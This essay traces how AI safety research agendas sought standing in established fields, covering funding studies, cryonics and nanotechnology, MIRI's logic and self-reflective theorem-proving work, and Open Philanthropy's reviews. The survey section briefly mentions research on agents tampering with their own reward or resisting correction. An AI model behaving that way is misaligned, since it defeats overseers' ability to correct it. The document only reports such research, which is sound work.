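# How AI safety research agendas gained traction by attaching to established scientific fields

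## What it means to attach a research agenda to an established field

In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States, opened a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had taken up AI safety out of concern about very capable future AI. The foundation asked for machine-learning systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. A researcher could win a grant and do good work without sharing Open Philanthropy's concern or even knowing about it.

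AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Around 2000, a few small groups began to work on the risk that systems far more capable than any then in existence might pursue ends nobody wanted. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Early alignment researchers had almost no university posts, journals or public money. Over the next twenty-five years, they and their successors restated their problems in the terms of mathematical logic, machine learning, control theory (the mathematics of steering a changing system), neuroscience and formal methods (techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification). Each restatement was meant to win standing, money and trained people, but it also gave people with other interests some say in which problems were studied.

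A research agenda is a set of problems and the reasons why solving them would serve some aim. Its *host field* is the established discipline whose language, methods, journals or funders the agenda's promoters adopt. They seek *legitimacy* there, meaning that the discipline or a funder accepts the work as proper research.

After that, the work can depart from its original aim in several ways. *Agenda drift* is a gradual, undeclared move away from the problem that justified the work, and perhaps nobody notices it. For example, a laboratory might win a grant to study whether an AI system could deceive its overseers, and five years later publish mostly on blurred photographs without anyone having decided on the change. *Deliberate redirection* is a change of aim that those in charge announce and give reasons for. According to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), the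 John A. Hartford Foundation judged in the early 1980s that American geriatric medicine was too small for an ageing population, withdrew from its other areas, and by 2012 had put $451 million into geriatrics. *Relabelling* means presenting work already under way as a contribution to a newly funded topic, as when a chemist who has studied fine powders for a decade starts calling them nanomaterials in the year the nanotechnology money arrives. A list of publications may look much the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires the original proposal, the dates, and some knowledge of what the people were doing before.

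### How disciplines admit and refuse

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary-work* in 1983 for scientists' efforts to separate science from what they regard as non-science. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical and tied to observed fact when arguing against clergymen, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when comparing it with the work of engineers and mechanics, who had plenty of practical successes of their own. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, draw on later work to distinguish symbolic boundaries, which consist in agreement on what a field is, from social boundaries, which control access to status, visibility and money. A newcomer can meet the agreed definition of a field and still be denied that access.

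In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer asked how people with different purposes work together. They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, its patron wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied animals wanted payment. These people never agreed on a purpose, but they could work together because they agreed on specimens, with standard notes on where and when each animal was caught. Star and Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough to remain recognisable across groups.

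A shared word can serve as a boundary object, something that groups with different purposes can cooperate around. To many machine-learning researchers, "robustness" means that a classifier stays accurate when someone adds noise to the input, while to a person worried about advanced AI, it may mean that a system will not become dangerous in circumstances its makers never tested. Both can sign the same call for research. But sharing the word does not keep their purposes aligned afterwards, and the side that writes the papers will determine what it means in practice.

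In 2005 Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of *scientific and intellectual movements*, which are collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the intellectual community. They expected such a movement to start when people of high standing have complaints against the dominant way of working. They argued that it does better when it has resources such as jobs and money, places where recruits can meet, and a way of framing its ideas that appeals to its audience's existing concerns. Frickel's history of genetic toxicology describes one such movement. In the late 1960s established geneticists, several of whom had studied mutations caused by radiation, began to press for research on mutations caused by chemicals. They founded a society, ran courses and developed tests, and they could appeal to public worry about pollution as well as to colleagues'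 interest in genes.

In this theory, an idea's truth is not enough to explain its success, so the theory is useful for comparing agendas whose merits are still disputed. It is less useful for explaining what happens to an idea while its promoters try to make it resonate.

### What money does to a scientist's choice of topic

In *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities about how they adapted to their funding. Their strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting to funding affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. Laudel extended the finding to fields that need expensive resources and had moved from standing budgets to outside grants. That would cover much experimental science, but perhaps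 not fields like logic that need few resources.

Changing the content of their research is only one way researchers respond to funders. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorted the responses into four types: researchers change the environment their resources come from, how they acquire resources, how they use them, or the research itself. A physicist who wins a grant for one project and uses the equipment to continue another has responded to the funder without changing the research much. Morris and Rip (2006), in *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system*, similarly found that life scientists in Britain used their own strategies and compromises to buffer the effects of policy on their work.

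The economist Kyle Myers put a price on turning. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used records of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs two kinds of grant competition side by side. In the open kind, scientists propose whatever they like within the agency's broad mission. In the targeted kind, the agency sets money aside for a topic of its own choosing and convenes a separate panel of reviewers. Comparing the two required a measure of how far each scientist would have to travel to answer a given call. Myers took it from software at the National Library of Medicine, as the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* explains. The software scores the similarity of two texts *a* and *b* like this:

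Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is how often topic *j* occurs in the literature as a whole, and λⱼ,ₓ is a weight that depends on how often the topic occurs in text *x*, which is either of the two texts being compared. They score high when the same rare topics come up often in both.

Myers measured how similar scientists' past publications were to the text of each funding call, then used the scores to model the decision to apply. In the model, a scientist weighs the expected gain, which depends on the money on offer and the number of likely rivals, against the difficulty of entering, which depends on how similar the call is to past work. The more strongly scientists respond to similarity relative to money, the more funding it takes to move them away from their past work. The working-paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*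 (2018) put the amount needed for a change of direction of one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a short distance between research topics. Myers's worked example starts from a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A nearby next project would be a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that this scientist would need about four times the expected grant money to be indifferent between the average project and the nearby one. Most of the response to a call also comes from scientists whose work is already very close to it. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times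 the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

These figures come from biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist with a general-purpose cluster may find it cheaper to change topic, though habits, reputation and specialised knowledge would still make the switch difficult. Targeted calls may still be worth the extra expense, because Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue them. But a funder with an ordinary budget who hopes to recruit a discipline will mostly attract researchers whose work is already close to the topic.

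Funders can respond by bringing their calls closer to the work scientists already do, sometimes without planning to. NIH staff told Myers that they write targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio and also under pressure from Congress, which asks for work on particular diseases. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on Zika, and the agency sought a vaccine through a broad call for countermeasures against a long list of viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Scientists in many neighbouring specialities could therefore apply.

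The best evidence on whether grant money changes what the winners study is discouraging. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how close each scientist's publications came to the text of the call, before and after, for winners, rejected applicants, and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, which Mancuso and Broström had expected because writing a proposal brings new ideas and contacts. They had also expected the grant itself to have an effect, but they found no statistically detectable difference between winners and rejected applicants in how fast they moved towards the topic.

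The application effect may partly reflect selection, since scientists who were about to turn towards a topic anyway are more likely to apply, and matching on past publications cannot fully remove that bias. Any movement may also be temporary. Myers's own data, as Mancuso and Broström report them, show that winners of targeted NIH grants at first published close to the call's objectives but moved away again a few years later.

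### Four questions

Put together, this work suggests what to ask whenever a safety agenda enters a host field.

1. What did the proposal say the work was for?
2. What does the host field count as a result? A logician wants a theorem, a machine-learning conference usually wants a better score on a shared test, and a control theorist wants a proof that a system stays within set limits.
3. What work did people then do, going by the methods and findings of their papers and not by the opening paragraph that explains why the subject matters?
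4. What would probably have happened anyway?

An attachment succeeds on its own terms if the work serves the stated purpose and would not otherwise have existed. Work that has moved from that purpose towards whatever the host field rewards has drifted, unless someone announced the change and gave reasons, in which case it was redirected. If the same people were doing the same work before the funding arrived, the work was probably relabelled.

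The fourth question is the hardest because we can't observe what would have happened without the grant. Sometimes we can look instead at what the winners published earlier, what the losers published later, and how neighbouring topics fared without special money. The Swedish study shows why these comparisons matter, because someone who looked only at the winners would have seen scientists turning towards the topic and credited the grants.

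### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the 2017 case studies of field-building for Open Philanthropy, and chose them partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as the organisation saw it in mid-2016. He found that most of the obvious ways to build a young field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, have been tried and often work. Two of the cases had gone badly, and these bear most directly on how a new field relates to an established host field.

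Cryonics is the preservation of people at low temperature when doctors can no longer save them, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. By Muehlhauser's count, about 250 people had undergone it since the 1960s. The obvious field for cryonics to attach to was cryobiology, the study of living material at low temperatures. But advocates of cryonics went to the popular press before they had done much scientific work, and they spoke dismissively of cryobiologists. They got a lot of attention, and some cryobiologists wrongly suspected that they were also getting large sums of money from it. Cryobiologists retaliated by calling cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They also passed over colleagues with cryonics connections for promotion in their societies, changed the societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage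 vessels, and urged California's funeral regulators to investigate.

That list comes from Mike Darwin, himself a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser flags the likely bias. At least one item does not depend on Darwin's word. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a bylaw that allowed it to refuse or expel members who took part in freezing the dead in anticipation of reviving them. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this exclusion mattered, since the doubtful feasibility of revival might explain the slow growth of cryonics by itself. That explanation seems more likely. Better manners would have got cryonicists a hearing, but they would fairly soon have been asked for evidence they did not have.

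Molecular nanotechnology did better at first. Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything the laws of nature allow by placing atoms one by one. By Muehlhauser's account, its advocates repeated the same mistakes, this time offending chemists. When the US government created its National Nanotechnology Initiative, officials largely left Drexler out, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, and President George W. Bush signed the act that gave it a basis in law in December 2003. Muehlhauser mistakenly dates the initiative to 2003 and credits it to Bush.

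Drexler published technical work both before and after the popular book, so "popular first, technical later" is too simple a description. W. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2012), which is on Muehlhauser's own reading list, begins Drexler's scientific career with a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, well before the popular book. A long technical treatise, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. The popular book certainly reached people whom the paper had not. McCray also credits the popular vision with a real part in nanotechnology's rise, because it gave journalists and politicians a picture of what control over atoms might bring. On that reading, Drexler's publicity helped create the opportunity from which Drexler was then excluded.

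The sociologist Stine Grodal, whose 2018 study Tao and Varshney summarise, describes how nanotechnology's boundary moved outwards and then inwards. The communities that entered the field early first widened its definition and welcomed new members. Service providers, entrepreneurs and university scientists then claimed the label because it had begun to bring money and prestige. Later the early communities saw their identity and resources under threat, so they narrowed the definition again and policed who belonged. Some of the latecomers left voluntarily for other fields. Muehlhauser describes a single boundary with chemists on the inside, whereas Grodal places university scientists among the groups that arrived late and for the resources. Both accounts can be true of different years, but Grodal's better explains how the name could spread so far while the original programme went almost unfunded.

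The answers to the four questions are fairly clear. Drexler's founding aim was to develop machines that build with atomic precision. The host fields counted new materials and measurements as results, and the programme mostly funded that kind of work. Much of it would surely have gone ahead under older names, though with less money. The federal programme as a whole did not drift from Drexler's aim, because its managers never adopted it. But people who had hoped the national initiative would pursue their kind of nanotechnology were still disappointed.

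Law and economics, a success from the same collection, shows how an established field can welcome a new agenda. The law professor Henry Manne raised money to teach economics to other law professors and to judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one of the seminars, according to figures Muehlhauser takes from the political scientist Steven Teles. Law schools adopted the subject because it gave their scholars new research to do. A young scholar could win tenure by applying a simple economic idea to bankruptcy. Conservative foundations paid for much of this in the hope of changing the law. Many of the scholars who took it up lean left or just wanted law to be more empirical, though the subfield as a whole still leans right. The funders got much of what they wanted from people who did not share their reasons, and a safety funder would hope for the same result.

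### Drift from what?

Whether an agenda has drifted depends on what AI safety is for, and researchers disagree about that. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three answers. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, it must be concerned, exclusively or mainly, with catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked but act on the Catastrophic Conception. As evidence, they cite mission statements, introductory essays, and a study by Ahmed and colleagues that defines the field's practitioners by their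 interest in catastrophic long-term events.

They defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. One is that it explains what the field's central projects have in common. Research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) or on the inner workings of models applies to current and future systems alike. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions both because of what was in its training text, so a definition that separates the two harms hides their shared cause. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, even though much of the field began with them.

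The other ground is practical. A community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more of it than one that rules some projects out beforehand. But this assumes that the broad community would rank its projects well, and no funder has a reliable ranking that runs from biased hiring software to human extinction. A funder convinced that extinction risk is neglected may do better with a narrow mandate than with a broad one that reviewers fill with the kinds of projects they already know how to judge. In reply to a related worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that catastrophic risks would keep their priority wherever they merited it, though they suspect that in most cases the risks would not merit it. Someone who suspects the opposite has little reason to accept the wider definition.

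They observe that two papers could run similar experiments on present systems, but only one might present its results as a contribution to the safety of future ones. This matters for judging attachment because that paper relies on an extra premise, that present and future systems are alike enough for the lesson to carry over, which the experiments themselves do not establish. An agenda can therefore drift without changing its experiments if people stop asking whether the premise holds. Another group's experiments can also come to count as safety research because someone has added a paragraph connecting them to future systems.

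Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) address the dispute in *AI Safety for Everyone* by surveying the literature. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research. They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, screened 2,783 items in total, and kept 383, which they sorted into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers (messy or corrupted data). The smallest, undesirable behaviour, contained research on whether an agent would tamper with its own reward or resist correction, along with the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Much of the rest resembles what engineers have long done for aircraft and power stations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary technological safety, and that a definition centred on existential risk excludes people who already work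 on AI safety.

The review's proportions are less reliable than its conclusion. Its search looked for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". Because "robust" is the standard statistical term for methods that cope with noise and outliers, the search was bound to return many papers on such methods. The review also leaves out the online forums where, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, some safety communities hold much of their discussion. Those communities are the most concerned with existential risk. These objections don't undermine the conclusion that a large body of safety research never depended on fear of superintelligence and would have continued without it.

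That body of research changes what should count as "drift". An engineer who has studied corrupted sensor data for twenty years does not abandon AI safety by taking a grant from people who worry about extinction. Under the Safety Conception, the engineer was doing AI safety all along. Drift should be measured against the aim written into the particular proposal, as its funders and promoters understood it at the time. Even that aim can be hard to identify, because a proposal with many signatures usually attracted them by leaving room for several aims.

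## Logic, theorem proving and a research community outside universities, from 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. From the start, its openly stated aim was to help people prepare for machines more intelligent than themselves. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of its work, MIRI spent years mainly explaining the problem through public writing and a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work.

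The research drew on mathematical logic and on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Soares and Fallenstein listed the problems MIRI wanted to solve in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. One was "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) gave an example that involves both logic and decision theory. Two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one copy cooperates, the other will too, and a good decision-maker should take that into account. But the program's code already determines its move, so one of the two moves it compares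 is mathematically impossible. A decision theory therefore has to explain what would happen if the program made the impossible move.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said MIRI used logic because mathematicians had already developed many tools for handling statements about what programs do. He said MIRI would use better tools when it had them.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

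An AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement needs a way to check that the new version will still pursue the old goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that testing would not be enough, because every change would carry an independent risk of disaster. If each of a hundred successive changes carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37 percent. Risk does not accumulate in this way if each change is proved safe from true axioms. Yudkowsky and a colleague, Herreshoff, therefore modelled agents that approve a successor only if they can prove it safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle for these agents.

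Let T be a formal theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". T can express □φ because logicians know how to code statements and proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove the statement. This is surprising, because □φ → φ seems to claim no more than that T's proofs are reliable. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

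- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, built by Gödel's method, for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In effect, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". It then assumes that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Since T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), the first two facts give □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. The third fact gives □ψ → □□ψ, so □ψ → □φ.
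3. With the assumption □φ → φ, this becomes □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ, and by the first fact T proves □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved. The first agent takes an action *a* only if T proves *a* → G, and its successor follows the same rule with the same T. The first agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, because a cleverer successor is built to find actions its maker did not. It does know that if the successor takes an action *b*, then T proves *b* → G. To conclude that *b* achieves the goal, it needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves *b* → G. The first agent therefore has to check each of the successor's possible actions itself, so it gains nothing by delegating.

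One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory, which adds to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true. That agent can approve a successor that uses plain T, but the successor can't approve another like itself. Starting with more such axioms allows more generations, each reasoning in a weaker theory than its parent, until the axioms run out.

Yudkowsky did not think real AI systems would work by proving theorems. He compared the problem to chess, arguing that someone who could not describe how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power would be too confused to build a practical chess program. A commenter on the post replied that there were countless ways to model a self-improving system, the Chinese economy among them, and that this one was very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal starting point at least lets researchers state exactly what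 it fails to cover.

I think the commenter had the stronger argument, at least about Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. So part of the difficulty came from the logical language MIRI had borrowed. Soares maintained that self-reference also causes trouble outside logic, and that a practical method that approximates an unworkable one probably won't work well either.

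Logicians had their own reasons to be interested, because the difficulty also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), which cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, shows that these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem. Safety researchers might hope for this kind of follow-up from logicians, but it came more than a decade after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work.

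### A theorem prover that reasons about itself

MIRI's closest contact with formal methods came through a collaboration between its researcher Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof) based on higher-order logic, or HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already described HOL inside HOL4, so they could use the "outer" logic to reason about an "inner" copy of it.

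Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that links the two. Given a suitable statement, it proves in outer HOL that the statement is true if inner HOL proves it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out doing this without a further assumption, so they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove it exists.

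Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides on replacements. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any updates it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Let LCA(*t*) mean that there are *t* of these cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs *v* only when it receives a proof that LCA(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is then:

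If inner HOL proves ∀*t* (LCA(*t*) → Safe(*t*, *v*)), then ∀*t* (LCA(*t* + 1) → Safe(*t*, *v*)).

Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal. But installing *v* uses one update, so a system that must stay safe for *t* + 1 updates needs *v* to stay safe for only *t*. These two changes cancel, so each version can require the same kind of proof from the next. This still assumes that LCA(*t*) holds for every *t*, which set theorists can derive by assuming a still larger kind of infinity.

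Anonymous referees accepted the paper for the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving in Nanjing, an ordinary venue in the host field. The paper hardly mentions advanced AI. The operating system served as a boundary object in Star and Griesemer's sense, since a verification researcher could treat it as a software problem and MIRI could treat it as a simplified model of a self-improving machine. Another motive for the work, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), was that theoretical work alone might leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The implementation did expose some difficulties that the theory had not suggested.

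The Future of Life Institute funded the next step, building toy agents that reason in this way, with one of its first grants to AI safety researchers. A year later Soares reported that the work was "slow going" because HOL itself needed development. He wanted to encourage the verification community to build tools that could handle adaptive systems, because he doubted that it would do so unprompted, but MIRI had no plan to build AI out of theorem provers.

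It is doubtful whether that nudge mattered. Fallenstein and Kumar themselves describe an earlier system, Milawa, that can replace its whole proof checker if given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could prove. More recently, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at a leading logic conference, proposed that programs should be free to modify themselves if each change comes with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts. In its main example, the checker allows a change that lets a running interpreter treat a number as an instruction to multiply, but rejects one that would double every result. The proposal builds on self-modifying programming languages from the 1980s and on language models' recent ability to write proofs. The paper cites Kumar's doctoral thesis but nothing by MIRI. The field seems to have reached a similar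 idea mostly independently of MIRI, though Kumar, a MIRI collaborator, contributed through his other work.

### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

Few people had both the expertise to judge work in logic and a view on AI risk, so in 2016 Open Philanthropy organised its own review of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five recent results, four of which had been written up. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of these four. The outside reviewers came from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result was still confidential, so only two people assessed it, from a presentation. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda related to safety. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

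Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, but also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. The paper did best by the host field's standards, but the two advisers who read it were much less convinced of its relevance to safety. One rated it about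 as promising as other safety proposals, and the other rated it less promising than usual, expecting future systems to rely on rules of thumb that happen to work.

All four advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) had a stake in a rival approach, having co-written a proposal that summer to study safety within machine learning. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to absorb its reasons. If so, outsiders could learn little about MIRI's progress from the review and would have almost no evidence except MIRI's own judgement.

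Soares traced the disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be much harder to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first. The first question is still unsettled, but later events count against his view on the second, because companies built the leading systems of the next decade with deep learning.

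Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) nevertheless described as its largest grant to date. It made the grant mainly for reasons other than the papers: MIRI had worked on the problem when few others did, its research was unlikely to attract traditional funders, and it had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that others would associate them with MIRI.

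A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) changed course and awarded $3.75 million over three years, enough for about half of MIRI's budget. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike other safety work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years. MIRI got this funding without first winning over the discipline, though the approval of one well-regarded outsider helped a great deal.

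MIRI has since moved away from this research, though its aim is much the same. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent-foundations team left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

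### Forums, training programmes and non-profits

Soares wrote that MIRI existed as a non-profit partly because its problems were often an "awkward fit for academia". Many others who shared MIRI's concerns also built their own institutions. They published on LessWrong, a web forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They set up non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and training programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers with mentors.

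The arrangement has grown quickly. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the MATS admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI". Some of that went to universities, so the figure overstates what the separate institutions received. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism of the community comes partly from within it.

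Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Within it, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and then read safety research on the community's forums. Their account makes this mechanism plausible, but they chose not to study parallel communities in depth, and an academic subfield with its own summer schools, journals and hiring networks might look similar.

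Transformer reports that researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Most journals don't have this barrier and let outsiders submit papers without knowing anyone there.

Many members of this community do not try to publish in academic venues. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, listed the three reasons he usually heard when he asked safety researchers outside academia why: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. A co-author with academic experience could reduce the effort behind the last two. The first is harder to address because people who publish only where their colleagues read will rarely meet anyone new they want to talk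 to.

### Speed, scrutiny and the original aim

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. University machine-learning researchers make similar complaints and also post papers online before review. So a safety researcher who skips the conference gives up less than a biologist who skips the journal, but still loses readers with no stake in the conclusion.

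One of the five MIRI results in the 2016 review concerned predicting outcomes that arrive after unlimited delays. An outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and said the paper should have used an existing framework for delayed feedback. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications that improved it. But he defended the unusual set-up, arguing that the standard simplifications would have broken its connection to the problem MIRI cared about.

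There is little evidence about scrutiny across the whole field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study. The test is also hard to pass, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Without a matching sample of ordinary machine-learning papers, we can't tell whether safety research does worse.

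Members of the community have also disagreed about whether to seek academic standing. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argued for joining universities because peer review forces researchers to be concrete and the public relies on academia to tell knowledge from quackery. One reader suggested that the community define the problems and academics solve them. Others replied that publication rewards work on current systems and subproblems that yield quick papers, and that nobody yet knew how to simplify alignment without losing what made it hard. The post's author accepted that some of this would happen but thought it better than being unable to measure progress at all.

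MIRI's record partly supports the sceptics. It kept working on the problems it had named, even though Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving them would be crucial to reducing the risk. But this independence also let MIRI spend years on an approach it eventually gave up.

Another commenter on the post predicted that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety of advanced AI, the university would accept, spend the money on what its professors were going to do anyway, and mention AI safety in its press releases. The commenter thought a grant for a particular project by a particular professor would be safer, because a funder could judge the project on its merits. In Mancuso and Broström's Swedish data, however, scientists who won targeted grants moved towards the topic no faster than those who applied and lost, so even project grants may not be enough to change what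 professors study.

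## The 2015 open letter and the first grants to university researchers

MIRI had approached logicians a few at a time. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit founded the year before, tried to interest the whole AI field at once by bringing 79 people to San Juan for a three-day conference. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included DeepMind's three founders, Google's director of research, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission. Most sessions dealt with economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", featured Elon Musk, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had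 just published *Superintelligence* (2014). The confidentiality rules probably made it easier for professors to discuss an intelligence explosion.

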